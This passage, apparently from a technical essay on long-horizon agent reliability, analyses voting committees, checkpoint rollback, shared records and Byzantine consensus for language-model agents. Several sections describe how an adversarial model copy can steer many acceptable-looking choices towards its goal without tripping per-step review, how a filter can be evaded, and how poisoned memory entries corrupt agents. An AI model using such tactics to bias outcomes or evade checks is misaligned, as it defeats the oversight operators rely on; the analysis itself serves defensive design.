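The tree is a worst case, but much ordinary work resembles it. If an agent copies a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, every later sum still computes. After a wrong but legal move in the Towers of Hanoi, the next prompt shows a legal position and the strategy still yields a move. In other tasks a mistake can become visible, as when an error early in a program stops it from compiling an hour later, and a system that can go back then has a reason to do so.

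### Checking and rolling back

A reliable check on each step removes the logarithmic factor from the total compute. Suppose a perfect check takes c times as much compute as a model call, and the system repeats each step until the check accepts. If one call errs with probability ε, an L-step task takes the equivalent of L(1+c)/(1−ε) calls on average and never fails. For 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate and c = 1, that is 2,020 calls, whereas five voters per step use 5,000 and still fail 1% of the time.

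Imperfect checks can take more model calls than voting. The checker from the earlier example accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five independent checks must accept each step to bring the same task down to a 1% failure rate. They often reject right answers too, so a step takes 3.1 attempts on average and about 13 calls in total, even if checking stops at the first rejection. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of model calls grows faster than L, by an extra factor of (L/δ)^0.16 for a checker of this quality.

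The system can also check less often. It runs k steps, checks the result, and returns to the last accepted checkpoint if the check fails. A block of k steps costs k + c and is entirely right with probability (1−ε)^k, so the average cost per step is

(1 + c/k)(1−ε)^(−k).

Checking more often takes more calls but leaves less work to repeat after an error. The best interval is about k = √(c/ε) steps, where each step takes one call, a check takes c calls, and ε is the error rate per step. Zhao and colleagues give the exact optimum as ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), with β = −ln(1−ε). For a 1% error rate and a check that takes four calls, the best interval is 18 steps, which takes 1.46 calls per step. Checking after every step takes 5.05 calls per step, and checking every 100 steps takes 2.8. With a single check at the end of 1,000 steps, the system would have to run the entire task about 23,000 times on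 average.

This optimum exists only if each check takes a fixed amount of work. If the checker must read every step in the block, the work grows with k and the best interval is one step. Long blocks may also make the checker less accurate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy fell more for finding the first error than for judging individual steps. That favours short blocks, and discarding a whole block over trying to locate the mistake inside it.

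Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, with chains of 16 modular arithmetic calculations in which each result feeds the next. They estimated beforehand that the model errs on 4.9% of steps, which implies that 45% of chains succeed without checking, and it succeeded on 51 of 100. When each check by a perfect checker counted as 1, 4 or 16 calls, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively used the fewest calls among the intervals tested, as the formula predicted.

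They then chose in advance a policy of checking every four steps and rolling back, with a target failure rate of 10%. On 100 new chains it failed once and used 25.2 calls per chain, as forecast. An unchecked chain uses 16 calls and fails about half the time. In a smaller test, 15 votes per step got all six chains right, using 240 calls each.

The rollback figure makes the method look slightly better than it would on most tasks. Ordinary code first condensed each block of four calculations into one, so the checker had only one calculation to test, and most tasks don't allow this. The test also contradicted the assumption of a uniform error rate, since some states in the chains produced wrong answers far more often than others.

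### Steps, blocks or whole trajectories

A committee can let each copy finish the whole task and vote only on the results, but this is usually less reliable than voting at every step with the same number of calls. With ten steps, three copies and a 1% error rate per step, each copy finishes without an error 90.4% of the time, so at least two of the three go wrong in 2.6% of cases. Voting at every step fails in only 0.30% of cases, because two errors then cause a failure only if they fall on the same step. For short tasks, voting only on the results fails roughly L times as often, where L is the number of steps.

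Meyerson and colleagues calculate the cost for blocks between these extremes. A vote on a block of m steps is useful only if all m are right, so the cost is about 1/p^(m−1) times that of voting on single steps. At p = 0.99, blocks of ten steps add 9% to the cost, blocks of a hundred multiply it by 2.7, and blocks of a thousand multiply it by 23,000. They conclude that a system should divide its task as finely as possible, but blocks of ten add little cost, and there can be good reasons to prefer them.

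*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied step-by-step voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n coloured pieces swap places in (n+1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each prompt gave the strategy and the current position. Most moves were almost always right, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time and usually in the same way, so adding votes cannot fix those steps.

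Their remedy was to look ahead. The system first collects several votes on the next move and accepts it if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. The system then counts which current move each plan implies until one option leads by three. A wrong move sometimes leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, so the model can correct it while writing the plan.

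| Model and pieces per side | One call per step | First-to-ahead-by-3 | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle from 4% to 96% with 16 pieces, but didn't raise it with 15, so hard steps can be present at one size and absent at the next. Lookahead isn't always better than voting. Qwen3-235B solved the 14-piece puzzle in every run with voting but in only 84% of runs with lookahead. Lookahead also can't help when the first votes agree on a wrong move, because the system then never looks ahead.

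A strong model may not need to divide a moderate task into steps. Zhao and colleagues linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, each depending on the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right on 65 of 70 chains in a single call. When it worked problem by problem with a checker, it got all 70 right but used about two and a half times as many input tokens. The difference in accuracy is small but favours the stepwise method.

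#### Choosing an action at every turn

Agents that work on real computers seldom have only one right action at each step, so their committees usually choose among proposed actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which an agent must complete by typing commands. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, and a second, stronger model picked the one to carry out.

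| Model proposing actions | One proposal | Four proposals | Eight proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The table gives the share of attempts that completed the task, averaged over two choosing models. Two proposals performed about the same as one. The agents also took 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the chooser avoided actions that repeated a failed command, but the method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens as the plain agent.

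For reliability, these gains are modest. Each chooser was also a stronger agent than the model it assisted. Bhandari and colleagues cite public scores of around 88% and 90% for the two choosers on the same benchmark, though with a different agent framework, so either would probably have done better alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's judgement, which is capability amplification. A single chooser is also a single point of failure, much like von Neumann's unreliable majority organ.

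#### Actions that cannot be undone

When an agent chooses before acting, the computer carries out only the chosen action, an advantage that the pass rates don't measure. Selecting among whole trajectories requires a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. A test laboratory can provide eight disposable machines, but an agent working on a user's laptop has only one. Bhandari and colleagues point out that restoring earlier states, which search methods and rollback both rely on, is often impractical on such a machine too.

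Some actions can't be undone. Rolling back 18 steps can reverse edits to a draft, but it can't recall an email that the seventh step sent to a customer. The checkpoint formula counts only the computation used to repeat a block, so it doesn't apply to a block that contains an irreversible step. A system should therefore check everything it has done just before each irreversible action, however recent the last checkpoint, and hold a vote on the action itself.

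Votes on irreversible steps can require a wide margin without adding many calls. If ten steps in a task of a thousand are irreversible, raising the required margin k from 3 to 5 on those ten adds about 20 calls. If each voter is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, this lowers each step's error rate from about one in a million to about one in ten billion.

### Estimating the error rate

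These calculations all require a value for p, and the direct way to get one is to sample steps whose right answers are known and count the errors. The samples should come from states the system reaches when every earlier step was correct, because only the first error matters.

If the test turns up no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where n is the number of trials. A policy with error rate e passes n trials with probability (1−e)^n, which is about 5% when e is 3/n and lower when e is higher. Ten thousand clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.03%. For a single copy to finish 1,000 steps with at most a 1% failure rate, its error rate would have to be below about 0.001%, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean trials.

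The requirement looks much lighter with voting. Three hundred trials without an error put the error rate below 1%, and at 1% the formula gives a 99% chance of completing a million steps with k = 4. Nearly all the confidence in that figure comes from assuming that every step is like the ones in the sample and that votes on the same step err independently, rather than from the trials.

Suppose that the average error rate is 1%, but one step in ten has a 10% error rate and the rest have none. Testing randomly chosen steps can't distinguish this from a uniform 1% error rate. But with five voters per step, the chance of failure over 1,000 steps is 58%, compared with 1% if the errors were uniform.

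Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors in long outputs are concentrated in this way. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They propose that correctness therefore depends mainly on a few key decisions, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If so, reliability falls with length more slowly than 0.99^L suggests, and extra votes are worthwhile only at those decisions. The argument combines results from other studies, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in the model on one benchmark. It also concerns tokens, which are much smaller units than an agent's actions.

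First-to-ahead voting already distributes its votes roughly as this argument recommends, since it stops early on easy steps and continues where answers disagree. Its margin k still has to suit the hardest steps, which an average doesn't reveal. A random sample of 10,000 steps from the Hanoi run had only a 1% chance of including step 10,241. Meyerson and colleagues tested their 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, that result is still consistent with both votes being wrong on up to 0.03% of steps, or about 300 steps in the full run.

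Sampling the same step many times is more informative than sampling many steps once. Pushkin and Abbé drew 50 answers for each of the 195 moves of the 13-piece puzzle, about as many calls as one pass over MAKER's 10,000 steps, and the hard moves stood out. Fifty correct answers out of 50 put an upper bound of about 6% on a step's error rate, which is low enough for voting to work. Nobody can do this for every step of a million-step task, but steps usually fall into kinds, and a tester can sample each kind repeatedly, including the rare ones.

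When nobody knows the right answers, disagreement between votes gives a rough estimate of p, the probability that a vote is correct. If only one wrong answer is possible, two independent votes differ with probability 2p(1−p), so a disagreement rate of 2% suggests that p is about 99%. The estimate misses mistakes that both votes share, so the true error rate may be higher.

The system can also use the votes to detect possible errors as it runs. It could abstain and hand a step to a person if nine votes leave the step undecided. With k = 3 and voters who are right 99% of the time, independent errors would cause less than one false alarm per million steps. This rule would also have stopped the system at step 10,241. It would not stop the system at a step where most voters make the same mistake, because the wrong answer would reach a lead of three within a few votes.

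## Keeping the voters on a common plan

Any voter in MAKER could take over at any step because the prompt contained the whole strategy and the current position. Most long tasks also depend on intentions that nobody has written down. Suppose three copies of a model, A, B and C, have to move a company's customer records to a new database. Each makes its own workable plan for which tables to move first, how to name the fields and when to merge duplicates. They vote on a first step, and A's proposal wins. B and C can see that step but not what A meant to do next.

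Christiano ran into this difficulty when he extended the three-agent vote from one decision to a sequence. When the committee picks an action, it commits itself to the voter who proposed it.

### What the votes are worth without a shared plan

Suppose a committee has three copies, each with a 1% chance of being adversarial for the whole trajectory. An adversarial copy can propose a good first step, so the others have no reason to vote against it. If all three first steps look equally good, the committee has to pick at random, and the winner is adversarial 1% of the time. If the other two copies then defer to the winner because only it knows its plan, the whole task fails 1% of the time, compared with 0.03% if failure required a majority of the three to be adversarial.

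Honest mistakes have much the same effect. Suppose all three copies are benign, each errs on 1% of steps, and the task has ten steps. Even if the first vote is as reliable as a full majority, only A knows the right action on the other nine steps. The task then fails 8.7% of the time, compared with 9.6% for one copy working alone and 0.3% for three copies that all know the plan.

B and C could instead keep proposing steps from their own schemes. If the committee picks at random at every step, all ten steps come from the same scheme in about one run in 20,000. In nearly all the other runs, the committee takes ten steps that are each reasonable on their own but produce a database that follows no single scheme.

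The other two voters can still refuse a plainly destructive step, but they would then have a half-finished migration that neither knows how to complete.

### A state that any voter can continue from

Christiano's remedy has a strong requirement. For any private state that one agent could generate, the agents together must be able to develop a consensus state that serves the same purpose. An agent's state is everything it carries from one step to the next, including its plan, its reasons and its half-formed conclusions. With a consensus state, any voter can propose the next action, and the others can check it against the shared plan.

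Christiano also allowed a weaker version, in which only two agents share a state and the third arbitrates if one of them fails. Suppose A and B share a plan, and C chooses between their proposals whenever they differ. If A and B each fail with probability ε, and C picks the wrong proposal with probability c, the committee's failure rate is

ε² + 2ε(1−ε)c.

With ε = 1% and c = 1%, this comes to 0.03%, exactly the rate for a majority of three. With c = 10% it is 0.21%, and if C can only guess, it is 1%, the same as for one copy. C needs to recognise a departure from the plan, but it doesn't need to be able to produce the plan itself. An adversarial partner would depart where C finds departures hardest to recognise, so measurements of c should concentrate on those cases.

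For copies of one language model, the simplest consensus state is the full text of A's work so far, including its reasoning. Given the same text, B has the same distribution over next actions as A, so it can continue as well as A could. But B also inherits A's misreadings, so its errors are no longer independent of A's. A short written plan leaves B more room to disagree but omits some of the information A had.

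### Majorities that nobody agrees with

A committee that votes on a plan item by item can end up with an incoherent plan, even if everything is written down. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old server. All three voters agree that it should do so if and only if the data is backed up and nobody still uses the server.

| | The data is backed up | Nobody uses the server | Delete the server |
|---|---|---|---|
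| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter is consistent and honest, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to this pattern in courts in 1986, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. If the committee votes on the two conditions separately and then acts on the results, it deletes the server against the wishes of two of its three members.

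That may be the right decision. Suppose each voter is right about each condition 90% of the time, the errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the vote on each condition splits two to one, each majority is right 90% of the time, and both are right 81% of the time. Acting on the conditions is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, but it would wrongly delete the server about one time in five. Before a step it can't undo, a committee should vote on the action as well as on the conditions, and abstain if the results conflict.

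#### How earlier votes bind later ones

The order of the votes can also decide the outcome. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies groups that settle linked questions one at a time under a rule of "priority to the past". If earlier decisions logically imply an answer to a new question, the group accepts that answer, even if the majority now disagrees.

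In one of List's examples, three members of a government vote on whether to raise spending on education, health and defence, and whether to raise taxes. All three agree that the three increases together would require higher taxes. Each member wants a different two of the increases, so each increase has a two-to-one majority, but no member wants higher taxes. If the tax vote comes first, the government rules out a tax rise, accepts the education and health increases, and then has to refuse the defence increase that most members want. If the tax vote comes last, the government accepts all three increases and has to raise taxes, which all its members oppose.

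List proves that changing the order of the questions can reverse a decision exactly when the group's views on the separate questions are jointly inconsistent, as the majorities are here. Switching to another voting rule doesn't remove the problem if the rule combines votes one question at a time, counts all voters equally, always reaches a verdict, and allows the voters any coherent set of views. When the questions include two separate claims and their conjunction, no such rule can guarantee a result that doesn't depend on the order.

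For an agent, the order often depends on accidents, such as which file it opens first. It can't undo some of its early steps, so these can bind it more tightly than a promise binds a minister. Whoever chooses the order also has power over the outcome. In many systems a single planning model chooses it, so that model deserves as much scrutiny as the voters.

Voters can also exploit the order of the votes. In List's example, when the tax vote comes first, the member who cares most about defence can vote against the health increase she favours, so that it fails and the defence increase passes. An adversarial voter could do the same over hundreds of steps.

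#### Ways to keep the plan coherent

One of List's solutions is to require a larger majority. Suppose a plan depends on m yes-or-no questions, and the committee accepts an answer only when more than (m−1)/m of the voters support it. Each accepted answer then has dissent from fewer than 1/m of the voters. Even if different people dissent on each question, together they make up less than the whole committee, so at least one voter agrees with every accepted answer. Since that voter's views are coherent, the accepted answers can't contradict each other. However, this takes more than two thirds of the votes for three linked questions and more than 95% for twenty. With twenty questions, a committee of twenty or fewer has to be unanimous on every one, and many will stay open.

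Majority voting is also safe if the voters can be ordered along a single dimension, for example from most to least cautious, so that the supporters of any proposal are all at one end. The majority then always agrees with the middle voter, whose views are coherent. Copies of one model that differ mainly in caution might come close to this ordering, though an adversarial voter has no reason to follow it. One can check whether the copies do by looking at a log of past votes.

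List also considers letting one member decide everything, which is coherent but gives up the protection of a committee. A compromise is for each voter to write a complete plan and for the committee to vote on whole plans. The winning plan is as coherent as its author, and the other voters have read it. In later votes, they can then decide whether an action follows the plan, which is more likely to have one right answer than the question of what to do next.

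### Replicated state machines

Engineers who run several copies of a computer service have a similar problem, since a backup of a bank's ledger is no use if its balances differ from the original's. Their standard solution is the replicated state machine, which Schneider set out in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990). A state machine consists of stored data and commands that change it. Because the commands are deterministic, copies that start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order give the same output, so any working copy can replace another.

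To stay on a common plan, every working copy must receive every request (agreement) and process the requests in the same order. The copies can get a common order by giving each request a unique number and processing the lowest-numbered request once no lower number can still arrive. Outvoting t copies that fail in arbitrary ways takes 2t+1 copies in total, but t+1 are enough if faulty copies simply stop.

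Schneider gives the example of a program that adjusts a machine according to a sensor. If the program reads the sensor directly, its output depends on how fast it runs, so two copies can produce different outputs. Schneider's solution is to have a separate process read the sensor and send the reading to the program as a request. A committee of agents can do the same with web pages, inboxes and file listings. Ordinary code fetches the page once and gives every voter the same copy, so a price that changes between two visits can't split the vote.

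#### Agreement despite a lying member

A dishonest sender could send different requests to different copies. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals surrounding a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. Engineers have since used "Byzantine" for any failure that includes deliberate deceit.

With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor can prevent agreement. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act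 differently by sending them different orders.

With four generals, one traitor can't stop the loyal ones from agreeing on a plan. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of its three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still each have two true reports. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision.

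In general, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m+1 generals. If 3m generals were enough, three generals could each play the part of m of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Unforgeable signatures on the messages remove this bound, because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order and a commander who signs two different orders exposes the lie.

When a single operator runs the committee, ordinary code usually carries the messages and can show every voter the same text. A voter can still lie, but it can't tell different voters different things, so a simple majority can outvote it. A requirement stricter than a simple majority matters when the members belong to different organisations and send unsigned messages directly to each other.

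Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. They argued that under majority voting, traitors can change the decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for one decision, but a voter who tips many close decisions the same way can greatly affect the whole sequence.

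### Why language models make this harder

Two copies of a language model given the same request may return different answers, and discussion can change those answers. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three agents that answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first agent switches to 13, the correct answer, which becomes the majority. A standard protocol would have committed to 17 in the first round.

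How often agents change their answers depends on the model. When Ruan and colleagues let agents exchange answers on 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1-8B changed its decision on 64 and DeepSeek-R1 on one. Their protocol, Aegean, commits to an answer only after enough agents have stably agreed on it. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, and accuracy stayed within 2.5%. However, Aegean assumes that a faulty agent stops responding and that agents improve when they read better reasoning. An adversarial agent that repeated the same answer every round would appear stable.

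A system can still use a state machine if the random part stays outside it. The models propose and vote, and ordinary code records the winning action as a numbered request. Every voter then works from the same list of decisions, even though none of them would produce that list again if rerun. Schneider treats the sensor's reading the same way as the model's choice is treated here.

#### Experiments on agreement

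Models do poorly when they have to work out for themselves how to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number, and none had a reason to prefer one result over another. In each of up to 50 rounds, each agent proposed a number, explained it and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if it ended with all honest agents holding the same number, and that number was one of their starting values.

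With no adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely warning the agents that some members might be malicious also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one adversary made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely ended on a bad result. If a system can hand the decision to a person, stalling is better than settling on a bad result, though an adversarial voter could use stalls to make the system useless. The study covers one adversarial strategy and two small models from 2025, so its percentages are a poor basis for predicting how current frontier models would do.

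Ordinary code can do this task easily. In this test, adversarial agents had to send everyone the same message, so if each agent had taken the median of the first round's numbers, all would have agreed at once. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran the game with fifteen honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B and some adversarial ones. Agreement often failed even when fewer than a third of the agents were adversarial, the range in which a reliable method exists. They then had code discard the highest and lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest. In one test with four adversarial agents and ten runs per setting, this raised agreement from 20% to 100%. The code discarded six numbers from each end in that test, so it didn't require an exact count of the adversaries.

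The adversarial agents in that test had not been told about the filter, and they pushed towards the extreme values that it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range. Plans also have no highest or lowest values to discard, and the study leaves agreement on plans to future work.

#### Designs that score answers

Answers in text need some other filter, and two recent designs use scores from the agents themselves. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) has one group of agents write answers and another score them on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a few extreme scores can't move it far. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the method got 71 right, against 64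 and 50 for two simpler voting rules. The comparison favors Jo's method, because Jo assumed that the simpler rules would accept a leader's answer of a fixed middling rank. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, the method chose a correct answer when there were six adversarial evaluators but failed when there were seven. The adversarial answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could spot them easily.

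In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers, drops some of those it scores below its own, and then revises its answer. An adversarial agent gains nothing by claiming to be confident, because the other agents don't use its rating of itself. In the paper's hardest test, four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversarial agents on competition mathematics. After six rounds, the honest majority was right on 93.3% of problems, compared with 10% under an older method that trusts self-reported confidence.

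However, the four honest agents outnumbered the adversaries and had been right on every problem before the discussion began, so a plain majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. That vote would have taken seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for the method, which makes n(1+2T) calls for n agents and T rounds. The scoring did help in other tests, where weaker honest agents often improved by reading better answers. Lee and colleagues tested only single-turn questions with a known right answer, so their results don't show whether agents can stay on one plan over many steps.

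### Putting the plan in a shared record

For now, the most practical way to keep voters on one plan is to write the plan and the current state in a record that they all read before every vote. The record should contain the goal, the chosen plan and the reasons for it, the system's actions and observations so far, and any promises it has made. In the database example, it would include the naming scheme and a note to merge duplicates after the last table has moved. If a later vote conflicts with a decision, the committee can use the recorded reasons to reconsider that decision, provided that the system can still undo the steps in question.

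A simple test is to give a fresh copy only the record and ask it for the next action. If fresh copies do about as well as the author of the plan, any voter can take over. If they do noticeably worse, the author is relying on information missing from the record, and the votes offer less protection than you would expect from their number.

Five voters who each read a 5,000-token record at each of 1,000 steps process 25 million tokens. If the record instead grows by 100 tokens per step and nobody shortens it, the total is about 250 million. Long tasks therefore need summaries to limit computation, but a summary can drop a promise or change a condition. If one model writes the summaries alone, its errors affect every later vote, just as von Neumann's faulty majority organ spoiled the output of three good machines. The committee should vote on summaries and on changes to the plan, as it does on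 actions.

The record also becomes a target, because a single false entry reaches every voter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. One attack in the survey used only ordinary queries to plant false memories, and 98.2% of its insertion attempts succeeded. Chu found that none of the surveyed benchmarks test attacks that last across sessions, so a good score on existing security tests is weak evidence that an agent can resist them.

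Only ordinary code should therefore write to the record, and it should label each entry with its source and the vote that approved it. A line from a web page then stays marked as an observation and can't be mistaken for a committee decision. Before an irreversible step, a fresh copy can also rederive the relevant conclusions from the stored observations. That would expose an altered conclusion, but it wouldn't help if the observation itself was a forged invoice.

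## How one adversarial voter can steer a sequence

Voting at every step stops an adversarial voter from carrying out any action that the other voters recognise as bad. However, the adversary can still influence discretionary choices, where several actions are acceptable and benign voters may differ. It can use these choices to steer the trajectory towards an outcome it wants through steps that each look acceptable.

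Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 400 orders in a year, and for every order two suppliers, X and Y, are equally good. One of the agent's three voters wants the money to go to X. A reviewer who checks the orders one by one will find nothing wrong, but can see from the yearly totals that X received about 300 orders and Y about 100.

### Drift under majority voting

The figure of 300 comes from a model that counts each order to X as +1 and each order to Y as −1. The two benign voters choose independently and at random, and the adversarial voter always chooses X. The benign voters both choose X a quarter of the time and both choose Y a quarter of the time, and in those cases the third vote makes no difference. They split the other half of the time, and the adversarial voter decides. X therefore wins 75% of the votes, and the total moves by ¾ − ¼ = ½ per step on average.

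Over 400 steps, the total drifts to about 200. With three benign voters, it would average zero with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so the adversarial voter has moved it by ten standard deviations. Three benign voters would reach a total of 200 about once in 10²⁴ runs.

Adding benign voters reduces the drift, but slowly. With n benign voters (n even) and one adversarial voter, the adversarial vote decides the step only when the benign voters split evenly. This happens with probability C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, or about √(2/(πn)), which is also the drift per step.

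| Benign voters | Drift per step | Drift over 400 steps | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 200 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 98 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 45 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.050 | 20 | 1.0 |

Over T steps the drift is T√(2/(πn)) and the natural spread is √T. The two are equal when n = 2T/π, or about 255 benign voters for 400 steps and 637 for 1,000 steps. Keeping the drift within the natural spread therefore requires the number of voters per step to grow in proportion to T, so the total number of votes grows as T². Protection against independent errors takes far fewer votes, since a task a thousand times longer needs only about four more voters per step.

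#### What the model assumes

In the model, every step is a discretionary choice of equal weight, benign votes are independent fair coin tosses, the adversarial voter knows which option serves its goal, and nobody looks at the running total. Real tasks differ from this, mostly in ways that help the committee.

An adversarial voter has less influence when the benign voters share a preference. Suppose each benign voter favours Y 70% of the time. An honest committee of three then chooses X on 22% of orders, and replacing one member with an adversarial voter raises this to 51%. In a large committee, even a mild shared preference is strong protection. A hundred benign voters tie on 8% of steps if each tosses a fair coin, but on only 1% if each leans 60 to 40 the same way. Agreement between copies of a model therefore makes a committee harder to steer, although it also makes the committee worse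 at correcting honest mistakes. Copies that always make the same choice never tie, so the adversarial voter never decides the outcome.

Benign voters can also push back if they can see the total. Suppose each one becomes half a percentage point more likely to choose Y for every unit by which X is ahead. The total then levels off at about 41, where both benign voters choose Y together on half the steps. An honest committee following the same rule would usually stay within about 6 of zero, so an adversarial voter can still shift the result, though by much less than 200. This works only if someone thought to record the total, and in most tasks nobody knows in advance which total an adversary cares about.

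#### Goals other than drift in one direction

An adversary may instead want the system to reach a particular state, or to pass through two states in a certain order. Haslegrave, Sauerwald and Sylvester (2020) studied a random walk on a network in which a controller chooses each step with probability ε and the step is random otherwise. This model goes back to *Biased random walks*, by Azar, Broder and colleagues. The 2020 paper, *Time Dependent Biased Random Walks*, proves that if a set of trajectories would occur with probability p without the controller, the controller can raise that probability to at least p^(1−ε).

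The three-voter model is a case of this with ε = ½, since the adversarial voter decides the half of the steps on which the other two split. It can therefore raise the probability of any one-in-a-million outcome to at least one in a thousand, and sometimes much higher. In the purchasing example, it raises the chance of a total of 200 or more from about 10⁻²⁴ to about one half.

In *Markov Chain Robustness*, Zuckerman proved limits on the adversary's influence. They depend on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which it no longer matters where the walk began. If the number of options at each state is bounded, and the adversary controls no more than about one step in √(mixing time), then outcomes that would be very rare in the long run without the adversary stay very rare. The drift calculation gives the same threshold with the length of the task in place of the mixing time, because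 the effects of steps in the purchasing model never fade. An adversary can accumulate less influence in work that regularly starts afresh, such as a series of unrelated customer requests, than in a single project where each step builds on earlier ones.

### Limits from research on collective coin flipping

A committee choosing between two equally good options is in effect tossing a coin together. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, asked how a group can do this when some members cheat. In the standard version of the problem, everyone hears every message, and the cheating members can hear the honest members' messages before sending their own.

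Majority voting among n voters withstands about √n adversarial voters, because the honest votes usually split with a margin of about that size. Suppose there are 101 voters and each honest one is equally likely to vote either way. One adversarial voter then gets the result it wants 54% of the time, ten get it 85% of the time, and twenty get it 98.7% of the time.

Other methods do better if the adversary has to choose which members to corrupt before the process starts. Dodis (2006), in *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*, explains that the group can elect a leader through several rounds of random choices and let the leader toss the coin, which tolerates any share of corrupt members below one half. But an adaptive adversary, who can corrupt members during the process, waits for the election and corrupts the winner. In a committee of language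 models, an adaptive adversary corresponds to a copy that turns bad halfway through, perhaps after reading a malicious document, rather than one that was bad from the start.

Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no method can withstand more than about √n adaptive corruptions, which would make majority voting as good as any. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved this in 1989 for methods in which each member sends a single bit. Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, extended it to messages of any length in a single round, if the method treats all members alike or if the adversary can read each message before deciding whether to replace it. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, then proved it for any number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, so more discussion can't raise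 the limit by much. The adversary in their proof can force one of the two results but can't always choose which one.

In that proof, the adversary estimates before each message how much the message is likely to change the expected result, and corrupts the sender with a probability proportional to that amount. If it corrupts the sender, it only biases the message towards the result it wants. The attacked process stays close to an honest one, so an observer looking for dramatic interventions may find none.

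Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) proved in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that when each member sends one bit per round, a method that withstands a fixed share of cheats needs more rounds as the group grows, even if the corruptions are chosen in advance. This growth is too slow to matter much for a committee of practical size.

These results all concern voters with no reason to prefer either option, so they are the worst case for a committee whose members do have reasons.

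#### From one coin toss to a sequence

The same square root appears if we treat each step as a player. In the purchasing example, an adversary needs to control only 20 of the 400 steps to move the total by one standard deviation. As one of three voters, it controls about 200.

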